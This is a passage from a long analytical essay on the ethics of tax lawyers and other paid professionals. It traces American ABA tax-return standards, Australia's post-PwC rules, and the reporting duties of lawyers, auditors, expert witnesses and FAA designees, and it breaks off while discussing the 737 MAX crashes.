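Suppose a self-employed designer spends $20,000 on a course and wants to deduct it as a business expense. The IRS has announced that it regards such courses as personal spending, and no court has ruled on the point. The designer's lawyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a court would allow the deduction. At a tax rate of 50%, the deduction would reduce the designer's tax by $10,000.

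Darrell would ask whether the IRS would probably contest the deduction. It would, and the courts have not ruled against the deduction, so the designer may claim it but should attach an explanatory note. Hellerstein would also want a note, and Paul probably would too, since the IRS has taken a public position on a clearly debatable point.

Under Bittker's approach the designer need not attach a note. But if the designer must honestly believe that the deduction is correct, it is hard to see how the designer can claim it when the lawyer expects to lose seven times in ten. Bittker seems to have applied his test less strictly, since, as Ventry notes, Bittker thought Opinion 314 reached the same conclusion as his own approach. Under Opinion 314 the designer claims the deduction, attaches nothing and pays $10,000 less unless the IRS asks about it.

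### Tax shelters and Opinion 346

Promoters later sold "reasonable basis" advice to strangers by putting a lawyer's opinion in the sales material for tax shelters, which are investments whose main attraction is the tax they save. Naive buyers took the opinion's presence as a sign that the scheme worked, while sophisticated buyers knew the scheme was doubtful but assumed that the opinion gave them something they could report on a return. In September 1980 the Treasury reported that it had identified 7,000 new shelter schemes since January and that abusive shelters had cost more than $5 billion in revenue (Ventry, 2022, *The Reaction to the 1980 Proposed Amendments to Circular 230*).

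The Treasury proposed a change to Circular 230 that would let practitioners write opinions for a tax shelter promoter's customers only if they concluded that the bulk of the tax benefits were "more likely than not" allowable. The Tax Section agreed that shelters were a problem but thought the Treasury lacked the authority to impose this standard. It also objected that the Treasury would be both "prosecutor and judge" of lawyers who represented clients against it.

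In 1982 the ABA's ethics committee set its own requirements for tax shelter opinions in Formal Opinion 346. The Treasury adopted matching rules in 1984. Hatfield (2021) identifies these rules in *The Rise of Law and the Fall of Circular 230* as the Treasury's first claim to regulate the substance of tax lawyers' work. According to Calvin Johnson, the rules required a lawyer to exercise due diligence over the value of the property on offer and to give an overall evaluation of whether the main tax benefits were more likely than not to materialise.

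Under Opinion 346, lawyers could still treat the IRS as an opponent. The committee was concerned with investors, who relied on opinions from lawyers they had never hired. The Treasury, which worried mainly about lost tax, benefited from the ABA's rules only because they made weak schemes harder to sell.

### The attempt to reverse the premise

In 1982 Congress began to penalise taxpayers who substantially understated their tax, unless they had "substantial authority" for their position or disclosed it on the return. A lawyer who followed Opinion 314 could now ethically recommend a return that would bring the client a penalty.

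Most members of the Tax Section thought their ethical standard should match the tax code's, but they disagreed about whether the code's standard was good enough to copy. The IRS did not count treatises, legal articles or lawyers' opinions as authority, or even its own private letter rulings, in which it tells a single taxpayer how it will treat a transaction. The section therefore chose a standard between "reasonable basis" and "substantial authority". A position had to be "meritorious", meaning the lawyer honestly believed a court might well uphold it and it had "a practical and realistic possibility of success". In the rare case where the lawyer could not tell whether a position qualified, the client could disclose it instead.

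In its May 1984 proposal, the section also rejected the ethics committee's premise, writing that "A tax return is not a submission in an adversary proceeding." It thought that even during an examination, lawyers should not treat the IRS as an adversary until the revenue agent had taken an adversarial position. The section reasoned that a return is the taxpayer's report to the government under a system of self-assessment, so it must be fair, and that the IRS examined too few returns, with too little expertise, to be an effective opponent. Bernard Wolfman, a professor of tax law, told a section meeting that "reasonable basis" had come to mean "anything you can articulate without laughing".

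The ethics committee answered in July 1985 with Formal Opinion 85-352. It accepted that a lawyer who helps with a return is both an adviser and an advocate, but held that the lawyer must often expect filing to be the first step towards an adversary relationship with the IRS. A lawyer now needed a good-faith belief that existing law, or a good-faith argument for changing it, supported the position, and the position needed "some realistic possibility of success" in court. The lawyer could still advise an undisclosed position that lacked substantial authority and that the lawyer expected to lose, as long as the lawyer told the client about the possible penalties. Opinion 314 continued to govern negotiations and settlements with the IRS.

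The committee had dropped the word "practical". James Lewis, who chaired the Tax Section, had explained why the word mattered. A client might be able to win only by taking a case through a series of hostile lower courts to the Supreme Court. If the client had no intention of doing that, the position would have a theoretical chance of success but no practical one.

The section tried to recover some of the lost ground through interpretation. In 1986 its task force wrote that a 5% or 10% chance was not "realistic", while a chance approaching one in three was. It also said that lawyers could not consider the odds of an audit, and denied that the ethics committee had meant to treat returns as adversarial. Ventry calls parts of this "wishful thinking", and the ethics committee never approved the report. But when Congress adopted the "realistic possibility" standard for return preparers, the Treasury's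 regulations gave it roughly the task force's one-in-three meaning.

### Do low audit rates show that the IRS is not an adversary?

The IRS examined 1.77% of returns in 1981, 1.55% in 1982 and about 1.2% by the middle of the decade, according to figures Ventry collected. The designer's deduction shows how these rates affected clients. Under the task force's reading, a 30% chance probably met the new standard. The penalty for a substantial understatement rose to 25% of the unpaid tax in 1986. The example assumes that the IRS picks returns at random, always spots the deduction in a return it examines, and takes every such case to court.

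- If the designer says nothing, the expected cost is 1.2% × 70% × $12,500, or $105.
- If the designer attaches a note and the IRS follows it up, there is no penalty and the expected cost is 70% × $10,000, or $7,000.

Disclosure therefore costs the designer about $6,900. The assumptions are crude, since the IRS looks harder at unusual returns and does not follow up every note, and the figures leave out interest and legal fees. But the assumptions would have to be very wrong for disclosure to be the cheaper choice. Tax lawyers called the gamble of not disclosing the "audit lottery".

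Theodore Falk, a critic of Opinion 85-352, agreed with the Tax Section that a return is not an adversarial document, but he disliked its use of weak enforcement to support that view. The argument implied that taxpayers could be less forthcoming if the government were better at catching them. Falk did not see why a taxpayer's legal duties or a lawyer's ethical ones should depend on the chance of getting caught. Ventry replies that the Tax Section meant only that the IRS was not an adversary, since it hardly ever appeared.

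Falk is right about taxpayers, who owe the same tax however many revenue agents the government employs. His objection is weaker against the rules for lawyers. The bar excuses a lawyer's zeal on the ground that the other side is well represented, and a low audit rate removes that excuse. This implies that lawyers would be freer to keep quiet if the IRS examined every return. Falk would have rejected that, but courts already accept something similar when both sides are present.

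Falk compared filing a return to applying for a driver's licence, which "is not a first step in a traffic proceeding". He saw the return as the taxpayer's proposal for complying with the law, an argument that does not depend on the audit rate. Calvin Johnson developed the contrast with a lawsuit. People file a complaint to get their day in court, whereas most taxpayers file a return hoping to avoid one. If a return were a kind of pleading, they would object when the IRS failed to examine it. One taxpayer in Colorado did sue to force an audit, but the judge dismissed the case in 1978.

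Johnson also pointed out that lawyers may try novel theories in a brief, while a taxpayer signs a return as true, correct and complete to the best of his or her knowledge. Anyone who wants to test a theory can pay the tax and sue for a refund. These points count heavily against treating a return as the start of litigation, but they do not show that taxpayers must flag every doubt, because a person can honestly sign a return that contains a close question.

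### Ventry's critique and the best reply to it

Ventry thinks the ethics committee's basic mistake was to derive tax lawyers' ethics from lawyers' general ethics, which are built around litigation, instead of from tax law. As a result, lawyers could recommend positions that exposed their own clients to penalties. The committee also thought a dispute was likely when a lawyer advised an aggressive position and unlikely when the position was safe. Ventry reads this as giving lawyers more freedom as advocates the more aggressive their advice was. Gwen Thayer Handelman, another critic, called the reasoning circular because the committee assumed the dispute that was supposed to justify the lawyer's aggression.

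Aggressive positions provoke disputes only if the IRS notices them, and the committee allowed lawyers to leave them undisclosed. This weakens the possible defense that the committee was merely being realistic in expecting disputes.

Ventry's most serious charge is that the opinion authorised lawyers to help clients evade tax. "Evade" is too strong if it means the crime, because criminal evasion generally requires that taxpayers knew their obligations and intentionally failed to meet them, according to CALI's *Regulating Tax Lawyering*. A client with a one-in-three chance of being right does not know that the tax is due. Congress could also have banned such positions outright, but instead it attached a financial penalty that clients could choose to risk. Calvin Johnson replies that Congress, by penalising conduct, declares it unethical and "no longer a matter of sport". The low audit rate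 also weakens the argument that Congress left the choice to clients, since the IRS hardly ever collects the penalty and clients therefore risk little.

Some writers deny that tax lawyers owe any duty to the tax system. *The Decline in Tax Adviser Professionalism in American Society* (Dzienkowski and Peroni, 2016), which supports such a duty, cites David Moraine and Camilla Watson as opponents. Moraine argues that the duty is inconsistent with the adversarial legal system that the Constitution established. Like Mark Johnson's defence of the adversarial process, this argument has little force for a return that nobody has questioned.

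The best reply to Ventry, which comes from the Tax Section's deliberations, is that if tax law sets the ethical standard, the Treasury and the IRS help write the limits on what opposing lawyers may advise. This was a problem in 1984, because the IRS would not count its private rulings as authority. The regulations now count those rulings, but they still do not treat lawyers' opinions or treatises as authority in themselves.

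Ventry's side can answer that the client may still take the position, as long as the client discloses it. The objection is therefore a good reason to let lawyers recommend positions that lack substantial authority, but a poor reason to let clients hide them.

### The American rules now

The law has moved towards that compromise unevenly. In 1986 the Treasury proposed aligning Circular 230 with the penalty on taxpayers, and the tax bar resisted. In 2007 Congress raised the standard for return preparers to "more likely than not" without consulting the bar or the Treasury. According to Hatfield, tax lawyers who had opposed "substantial authority" for decades then united behind it as the lesser evil. Congress enacted that standard retroactively in 2008.

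The table shows the main standards. Most of the percentages are practitioners' rules of thumb reported by CALI and the 1986 task force, not statutory definitions.

| Standard | Rough chance of winning in court | Where it has applied |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | 10–20% | Undisclosed positions under Opinion 314; now only disclosed positions |
| Realistic possibility of success | About one in three | Opinion 85-352; the preparer penalty from 1989 to 2007 |
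| Substantial authority | About 40% | The taxpayer penalty since 1982; undisclosed positions under the preparer penalty since 2008 |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Tax shelters, even if the taxpayer discloses the position |

Preparers whose position falls short of the standard, and who knew or should have known about it, pay a penalty of $1,000 or half their income from the return, whichever is greater, unless they show reasonable cause and good faith. A lawyer who doesn't fill in the form may still count as a preparer by advising on an entry after a transaction, though advice given beforehand generally doesn't count. Under the regulations, nobody may consider the chance of escaping an audit when deciding whether a position meets the standard.

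Today the designer's 30% chance falls short of substantial authority but is well above a reasonable basis, so the designer can claim the deduction if the return discloses it on an IRS form. Darrell would have reached the same result by asking how the IRS would react. If the chance were 45%, Darrell would still want a note because the IRS would still object, but the current rules would not require the designer to disclose the deduction. The current method is closer to Bittker's, with a set threshold, a set form and a penalty.

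According to Dzienkowski and Peroni, Circular 230 contains matching standards. The Treasury tried in 2011 to extend its control to commercial preparers but lost in court. According to Hatfield, those defeats also ended its claim to regulate lawyers who are not representing clients in IRS proceedings. The Treasury's disciplinary power is therefore most secure over lawyers who are dealing with the IRS on a client's behalf, and doubtful over those who only give advice. The statutory penalty still applies to anyone who counts as a preparer.

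Under the circular, a practitioner who finds an error in a return the client has filed must promptly tell the client about it and explain the consequences, but does not have to tell the IRS. If the IRS properly requests records, the practitioner must hand them over unless there are reasonable grounds to believe they are privileged.

### Australia after the PwC leak

Australia has placed stricter requirements on tax advisers since a scandal at PwC Australia. Peter Collins, a tax partner at the firm, advised the Treasury on planned rules against tax avoidance by multinational companies and signed confidentiality agreements. He shared confidential information with colleagues, and the firm used it to win work from companies that the rules would affect. The Tax Practitioners Board, which registers tax agents, terminated his registration in 2022 and barred him from reapplying for two years. After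 the firm's internal emails became public in 2023, its chief executive stepped down and the firm sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

Collins was wrong whether or not tax advisers owe duties to the public as well as to their clients, because he broke a promise of confidentiality to the government. But after the leak, it was hard to keep treating advisers' integrity as a matter between them and their clients. In 2024 the government added eight obligations to the code for tax agents. Some respond directly to the leak, such as the duties to protect confidential information received from the government and to manage conflicts of interest when working for it.

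The duty not to make false statements also covers ordinary tax work. Agents must not make or prepare a statement to the tax office that they know, or ought reasonably to know, is false or misleading in a material respect. Accountants protested that the first version of the rule would also force them to inform on clients whose earlier statements turned out to be wrong, and the government amended it later that year.

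Under the amended text, an agent with reasonable grounds to believe that a client's statement was materially false must advise the client to correct it and must explain the consequences of refusing. If the client refuses and the error was more than an innocent mistake, the agent must withdraw. Where the client's conduct has caused or may cause substantial harm to others, the agent must also take whatever further action is appropriate in the public interest, which can include notifying the authorities.

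An American practitioner can stop after telling the client, whereas an Australian agent may have to give up the client and, in serious cases, notify the tax office. But the Australian agent decides whether the harm is "substantial" and which action is "appropriate", and has a financial reason to decide that the duty does not apply. Bittker made much the same complaint about "debatable" items.

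## When does the law put a paid professional's public duty first?

Lawmakers and judges have given some other professionals firmer instructions than Australia gives its tax agents, often after scandals in which well-paid people saw the problem but didn't tell anyone who could stop it.

Four of these rules form a rough scale of how far a professional's public duty comes before the duty to the client. Lawyers for companies listed in the United States must take evidence of wrongdoing up to the client's board if necessary, and may stop there. If the board does nothing, auditors of the same companies must make sure that the regulator finds out. Auditors of British banks must go to the regulator themselves. From the moment they agree to give evidence, expert witnesses in England owe the court a duty that overrides any obligation to the client.

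Suppose a property developer can no longer pay the interest on a large loan. The lender's managers quietly lend the developer more money to cover the interest and report the original loan as healthy, so the lender's published profits are false. Professionals who discover this have different duties depending on their job and country.

### Lawyers for listed companies

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 307 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American securities markets, to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent listed companies before it, including a rule that they report evidence of wrongdoing internally. In *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance*, a speech she gave while serving on the SEC, Lee (2022) recalled that Congress acted because it feared lawyers often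 served the executives who hired them instead of the company and its shareholders. The company is the client, so Congress was asking lawyers to stay loyal to their client.

Under the SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003), a lawyer's duty to report begins when the lawyer has credible evidence that would make it "unreasonable, under the circumstances, for a prudent and competent attorney not to conclude" that a material violation is reasonably likely. Because of the double negative, a lawyer does not have to report if prudent lawyers could disagree about what the evidence shows.

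After reading emails that explain what the new loans are for, the lender's lawyer would have to tell the chief legal officer, or both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. If they did not respond appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer would have to go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (2022), the lawyer can instead take the matter to a special legal compliance committee, if the company has one.

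The lawyer has no further duty, but may also tell the SEC if that is necessary to prevent a violation likely to cause the company or its investors substantial financial injury. This permission is wider than the one in Washington's rule for lawyers, which covers only injury to the client. The SEC can fine lawyers who break its rule, censure them or bar them from practising before it. Private parties cannot sue under the rule, and a lawyer who complies in good faith is safe from discipline under inconsistent state standards.

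The SEC had proposed a stronger rule in November 2002. An outside lawyer who got no proper response, and who believed that a violation was continuing and would cause substantial injury, would have had to resign and notify the SEC within one business day. The notice would have contained no details beyond the phrase "professional considerations", but the lawyer would also have had to disown any SEC filing that the lawyer had helped prepare and now thought might be misleading. Lawyers called this "noisy withdrawal". It would have formally preserved the client's secrets, but any competent official would have known from the notice where to start investigating.

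When it adopted the reporting-up rule, the SEC (2003) extended the comment period on noisy withdrawal and offered an alternative in which the lawyer would still resign but the company would have to disclose the resignation, normally within two business days. CityBar, New York City's bar association, objected that Congress had not authorised either version and asked the SEC to give the reporting-up rule time to work. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, replied that the SEC had the authority and could properly displace state bar standards for lawyers who practise before it. The wording of section 307 gives Public Citizen some support, because Congress asked for minimum standards "including" a reporting-up rule, which suggests that the SEC could add others. But if Congress had meant to override every state's confidentiality rules, it would probably have mentioned them. The SEC adopted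 neither version.

Noisy withdrawal would have mattered most where a company's leaders already knew of the problem. *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers After Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cramton, Cohen and Koniak, 2004) begins with the case of Spiegel, a catalogue retailer. In 2002 Spiegel's auditor doubted that the company could stay in business. Its lawyers advised it to file its annual report, which would have revealed the auditor's doubt, but the company held the report back for months. Reporting up could not have helped investors much, because the lawyers would have been reporting to the people who were withholding the information.

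The SEC had still brought no cases under the reporting-up rule by June 2022, according to the Harvard forum. Cooley PubCo (2022), a law firm's blog, quotes Lee's complaint that the SEC had adopted only one of the standards Congress wanted and then failed to enforce it. Lawyers may simply obey the rule, but the SEC would have great difficulty detecting violations, because the report never leaves the company, privilege usually covers the conversation, and the people who know that a lawyer kept quiet tend to be the ones who benefited.

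The rule may still have some effect. A lawyer can more easily raise a concern with a chief executive by citing a federal regulation than by appealing to conscience alone. The American Bar Association also loosened its own confidentiality rules in 2003, within months of the SEC's decision. CityBar wanted time to see whether reporting up worked, but two decades later there was still too little evidence to tell.

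### The auditor as "public watchdog"

Courts have described the auditor's position very differently, most famously in a tax case, *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984). The accounting firm Arthur Young audited the oil company Amerada Hess. While examining the company's tax returns for 1972 to 1974, the IRS found $7,830 of questionable payments from a "special disbursement account" and opened a criminal investigation. It then demanded all the firm's files on the company.

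The files included the auditor's tax accrual workpapers. A company sets money aside in case it has to pay more tax than it reported. To check whether it has set aside enough, the auditor goes through the return item by item, asks managers about their most aggressive positions and estimates what each would cost if the IRS won. The workpapers therefore show an investigator where the return is weakest. Amerada told Arthur Young not to hand them over.

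A federal appeals court sided with the company, reasoning that managers would stop confiding in auditors if the IRS could read the auditors' notes. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that part of the decision. The law protects a lawyer's working papers because a lawyer is a loyal representative who must present the client's case as favourably as possible. But an auditor who certifies public accounts takes on "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". Chief Justice Warren Burger called this a "public watchdog" function that required total independence from the client.

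The Court also reasoned that companies would still confide in their auditors, because an auditor who cannot get enough information must not give a clean opinion, and no responsible management would risk its standing with investors to hide a doubtful tax position. This argument depends on auditors being willing to qualify their opinions on companies that pay them, and field experiments on who pays auditors give some reason to doubt that they are.

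The Court decided less than readers sometimes take from the watchdog passage. Burger wrote that the auditor owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public, but he did not include the IRS. The IRS got the papers because Congress had given it a broad power to demand documents, and the Court saw no reason to create an exception. Arthur Young had to hand over its notes when the IRS asked, but it had no duty to volunteer the weak points it had found. The Court thought it was the IRS's job to determine whether a corporate taxpayer had stretched the law, which is close to Opinion 314's view of the IRS.

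Later cases tested how far the decision went. The Justice Department's brief in *Textron Inc. v. United States* relied on it in a dispute over workpapers that the company's own staff had prepared, and the government won. In a case about Dow Chemical, according to Miller & Chevalier, the government argued that a memo by Dow's auditor, Deloitte, could not be protected as a lawyer's work because auditors have a responsibility to the investing public. The appeals court disagreed in 2010. The memo recorded the thoughts of Dow's lawyers, and Dow had not given up protection by sharing them with Deloitte, because an independent auditor is not the client's adversary, even though it has duties to the public.

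### Section 10A

Congress created a duty to volunteer information in December 1995, when it added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The text in the U.S. Code sets out the following steps:

1. The auditor comes across signs of an illegal act, whether or not it seems material, and determines whether one has probably occurred and how it affects the accounts.
2. The auditor tells management and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
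3. The auditor reports to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, management and the board have not dealt with it properly, and the auditor would therefore expect to resign or to depart from its standard audit report.
4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must send the SEC its own report within one more business day.

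If the lender's board received the auditor's report on a Monday, it would have to notify the SEC by Tuesday. If it didn't, the auditor would have to send the SEC the report by Wednesday. The auditor may resign, but must still send the report.

Private parties cannot sue the auditor over a statement in the report. If an accounting firm wilfully fails to send a required report, the SEC can fine the firm and anyone else who caused the failure, which could include an executive who persuaded the auditor to wait.

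Companies and auditors have rarely filed these reports. According to *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, the SEC had received six by mid-December 1999 and 29 by mid-May 2003. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) gives an average of about five a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in total. The SEC let its paperwork approval for the reports lapse in 2021 because agencies do not need approval for a form that fewer than ten people a year fill in.

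SEC staff and accountants already disagreed in 2000 about why there were so few section 10A reports, according to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000). The accountants' professional body told GAO that companies usually correct problems once the auditor raises them. That would make section 10A a success, because the threat of a report would be enough to get problems corrected and few reports would be needed. The SEC's 2025 statement gives this explanation some support by describing the requirement as leverage that auditors can use to make managers correct illegal acts. It also attributes the low number to the high threshold, since all three conditions for a report to the board must be met.

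GAO's figures suggest that auditors also failed to make some of the reports they owed. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to make a report that it thought was required, or one for every four reports it had received. It presumably missed other failures, since it tends to look closely at an audit only after a company has got into trouble. Five of the auditors accepted suspensions of between one and ten years. In the same period the SEC was handling about 600 enforcement cases a year, of which 23%, or nearly 140, involved accounting or auditing, but it received only about seven section 10A reports a year. The SEC therefore learned about most accounting frauds in other ways. The gap does not measure dishonesty, because many of the cases involved frauds that the auditor never noticed.

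The reports the SEC did receive were useful. Of the 29 companies named by 2003, the SEC had already taken action against eight and was actively investigating ten. It closed the other eleven cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had agreed to fix the problem.

Outsiders know much less about later years. The journalist Francine McKenna (2012) asked the SEC for its section 10A reports from January 2007 to September 2011, a period that included the financial crisis. The SEC withheld them as investigative records. She also asked how many actions it had brought against auditors in those years for failing to report, and the SEC found no record of any.

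The duty to report also gives auditors a reason not to look too hard, because they don't have to start the process unless they conclude that an illegal act is likely. Congress anticipated this and required auditors to use procedures designed to detect illegal acts that directly affect the accounts. The SEC relied on that requirement in 2011, when it sanctioned PricewaterhouseCoopers' Indian affiliates over their audits of Satyam, whose fraud they had missed. As McKenna points out, this let the SEC punish the firms without showing that they knew of the fraud.

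All of this depends on how actively the SEC enforces the rules, which varies. Cornerstone Research's *Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* reports 68% fewer SEC accounting and auditing actions in 2025 than in 2024. The 2025 total was only a fifth of the annual average for the previous eight years.

### Auditors of British banks

Johnson Matthey Bankers, the banking arm of a London bullion dealer, had lent far too much to a few borrowers who could not repay it. In October 1984 the Bank of England, which then supervised British banks, bought it for £1 to prevent a wider panic. The auditor was the British firm of Arthur Young. At the time, an auditor worried about a bank could not safely approach the supervisor without the bank's consent, because of the auditor's duty of confidentiality.

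The Banking Act 1987 allowed auditors to give the Bank of England relevant information in good faith without breaching any duty to their client. Parliament did not require them to do so and left the accounting profession to write guidance on when they should.

In July 1991 the Bank of England closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) after the auditor, Price Waterhouse, reported fraud on a huge scale. Price Waterhouse had told BCCI's directors more than a year earlier that it suspected some transactions were false. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official inquiry, recommended turning auditors' permission to report to the regulator into a duty, and regulations did so in 1994. He also criticised the Bank of England for failing to pursue the truth about BCCI vigorously enough.

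The duty now comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and regulations made under it. It covers the auditors of banks, insurers and many other financial firms. They report to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks, or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. An auditor must report if, for example, they reasonably believe that the firm may have broken a regulatory requirement in a way that may be of material significance to the regulator, or that it may be unable to stay in business.

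The word "may" makes this duty much wider than section 10A. An American auditor who found the disguised loans would have to give the lender's managers and board a chance to correct the accounts, and if they did, the auditor would not have to tell the SEC. A London auditor would have to tell the regulator even if the managers corrected the accounts immediately, because a regulator would want to know that they had disguised a bad loan.

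Britain also protects auditors more broadly. The American immunity covers statements in the formal reports that section 10A requires, but not an earlier call to the SEC about a suspicion. British auditors breach no duty by giving the regulator information or an opinion, even unasked, if they act in good faith and reasonably believe it is relevant to the regulator's work. This protection applies to contractual promises of secrecy as well as the general law of confidence.

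The regulators can fine auditors who fail to report, or disqualify them from auditing regulated firms. In August 2024 the FCA fined PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) £15 million, the first time it had fined an audit firm. PwC had audited London Capital & Finance, which sold high-risk bonds to the public and later collapsed, losing thousands of investors money. During the audit of the company's 2016 accounts, a senior person there behaved aggressively towards the auditors, the company gave them misleading information, and they came to suspect fraud. They later satisfied themselves that the accounts were accurate and signed them, but the FCA said they should still have reported their suspicion. Under section 10A, an auditor who had resolved its doubts about the accounts would probably have had nothing to report.

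A direct duty to the regulator works only if the regulator is willing to listen. In 2011 a House of Lords committee found that supervisors and bank auditors had hardly met in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and called this a dereliction of duty by both. Parliament then required the PRA to make arrangements for exchanging information and opinions with the auditors of the firms it supervises, so both sides now have obligations.

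### Expert witnesses in England

An expert witness in an English civil court owes an overriding duty to the court, even when nobody has broken the law. The modern form of this duty comes from a shipping dispute. The *Ikarian Reefer* ran aground off West Africa in 1985 and caught fire, and the insurers alleged that the owners had arranged it. In 1993 the trial judge, Mr Justice Cresswell, complained that some of the experts had misunderstood their role and made the trial longer. He said that experts should give independent opinions uninfluenced by the pressures of the lawsuit, include facts that count against their conclusions, and tell the other side if they change their minds. Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which took effect in 1999, made the duty to the court an overriding one.

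Suppose the lender's shareholders sue, and the lender hires an accountant to value the loan. If the accountant discovers that the interest came from new loans, she must account for this in the valuation and mention it in the report, whatever the lender would prefer.

Judges can enforce the duty directly, because they read the report and can watch the expert answer questions. They can order an expert who has flagrantly disregarded the duty to pay some of the costs of the case, and a professional body can discipline the expert over the same evidence. In the worst cases the expert can go to prison. Asef Zafar, a doctor, examined a man after a car accident and reported that he had recovered in about a week. The man's solicitor asked for a change, and Zafar produced a second report that did not mention the first and said the pain had continued. In 2018 a judge gave him a suspended prison sentence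 for contempt of court. The Court of Appeal thought the sentence was too lenient but did not increase it.

Courts found it harder to decide whether clients could sue their own experts. Until 2011 clients could not, because judges feared that the threat of a lawsuit would make experts hesitate to admit anything that helped the other side. In *Jones v Kaney*, an injured motorcyclist had hired a psychologist, who first found that he had post-traumatic stress disorder. She then signed a joint statement with the opposing expert, which recorded that he did not have the disorder and that she had found him deceitful. According to his claim, she admitted that the statement did not reflect what she had agreed and that she had felt under pressure to sign. He settled for much less than he had hoped.

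The Supreme Court abolished the immunity by five votes to two. The majority reasoned that clients hire an expert on the understanding that the expert will be honest with the court, so an expert who properly concedes a weak point has not let the client down. Clients can sue over a careless concession, but not over an honest and competent one. The majority also noted that English advocates had lost a similar immunity about a decade earlier, and did not think this had made them less candid with the court. The dissenting judges worried that disappointed clients would sue experts who had changed their minds for good reasons, and that experts would become less willing to change their minds.

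The majority's distinction is sound, but it leaves experts exposed to lawsuits from their own clients. A careful expert would win such a case, but only after a year or two of legal fees and worry. Opponents in the original lawsuit still cannot sue an expert over what the expert told the court.

The duty also has a large gap, because a client who dislikes an expert's draft can usually leave it out of the case, and privilege often keeps it secret. English judges sometimes let a party change experts only if it discloses the first expert's report, which narrows the gap. But the lender that wanted a flattering valuation could still ask several accountants privately before choosing one for the court. A British bank can't hide its auditor's serious suspicion by changing auditors, because the auditor must report it either way.

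### Recipient, trigger, immunity and discipline

The four rules assign these things differently.

| Professional | Who must receive the information | What starts the duty | Protection | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer for a listed US company | Chief legal officer, then the board | Evidence of a material violation that no prudent lawyer could dismiss | No private claims under the rule; no state discipline for good-faith compliance | SEC fine, censure or ban |
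| Auditor of a listed US company | The board; then the SEC, from the board or the auditor | A material illegal act that the company leaves uncorrected | No private liability for statements in the report | SEC fine or suspension |
| Auditor of a British bank | PRA or FCA | Reasonable belief that a breach may matter to the regulator | Good-faith reports breach no duty | Regulator's fine or disqualification |
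| Expert witness in England | The judge | Agreeing to give evidence | Opponents cannot sue; the client can sue over carelessness | Costs, professional discipline, contempt |

A confidential report needs a specific recipient. Nobody can hand one to the "investing public" of the *Arthur Young* opinion, whereas a section 10A report goes to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, which passes it to the enforcement staff. Secrecy at that stage lets an auditor report a suspicion without ruining a company that may be innocent, but investors keep buying the shares in the meantime, and outsiders such as McKenna cannot check what the SEC did with the report.

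The choice of trigger involves a harder compromise. A high threshold, like the SEC's for lawyers, protects clients from false alarms but makes it easy for a reluctant professional to decide that the evidence is too weak. A low threshold makes that excuse harder to use but risks swamping the regulator. British businesses, mostly banks, file hundreds of thousands of money-laundering reports a year, many of them defensive, and investigators can follow up only a fraction. The British rule for auditors avoids most of this problem because it applies to a few thousand firms and requires auditors to judge whether a matter is significant enough to concern the regulator.

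Without immunity, a professional might have to breach one legal duty to perform another. But immunity should cover the act of reporting, not the quality of the work. If auditors could never be liable for anything they had mentioned to a regulator, a careless auditor could escape liability for poor work by reporting every doubt. English law comes close to the right balance for experts, although it exposes honest ones to some litigation.

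Discipline requires someone with the power to punish silence, which all four rules provide, and someone likely to notice it. An opposing party, usually with its own expert, has every reason to find what an English expert left out. Regulators often discover an auditor's silence only when the company fails, but the auditor's workpapers then show what the auditor knew. A company lawyer's silence is much harder to discover because the company can claim privilege over the files. The SEC may see them only if the company chooses to cooperate, or if it goes bankrupt and the trustee waives the privilege.

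## What is owed by inspectors who are paid by industry and act for the state?

Officials decide how to respond when a bank's auditor reports a suspicion, whereas a delegate uses the state's power to make the official decision. In the United States, an engineer on an aircraft maker's payroll can sign the certificate that allows a new airliner to fly. In the European Union, a private firm paid by the manufacturer can clear a breast implant for sale in every member state.

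Auditors had no duty to report fraud to the SEC until Congress passed section 10A, but a delegate takes on a public duty by accepting the power to act for the regulator. Anyone who signs for a regulator has agreed to apply the regulator's standard, and the employer's delivery schedule does not justify signing before that standard is met. Hardly anyone disputes this, but delegates still find it hard to act on the duty when the company decides their pay or when they see only what the company shows them.

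### Engineers who sign for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. It has long relied on "designees", private engineers, pilots and inspectors whom it appoints to do checks on its behalf. Some are consultants hired by a manufacturer, and others are the manufacturer's employees. In 2005 the FAA also created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it approves a whole unit inside a company and the company chooses the unit's members.

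The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit, whose members are Boeing employees, as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, says that Boeing's ordinary engineers supply data to the unit, which decides whether the data meet the FAA's standards, while the FAA supervises and audits the unit. Members check parts of new designs and can also issue the airworthiness certificate for each finished plane, the last step in production.

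Individual designees had dealt directly with an FAA official, but under the newer arrangement, unit members dealt mainly with the unit's managers, who also worked for Boeing.

### Pressure on the 737 MAX engineers

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new software function, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. In the first crash, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the pilots lost control.

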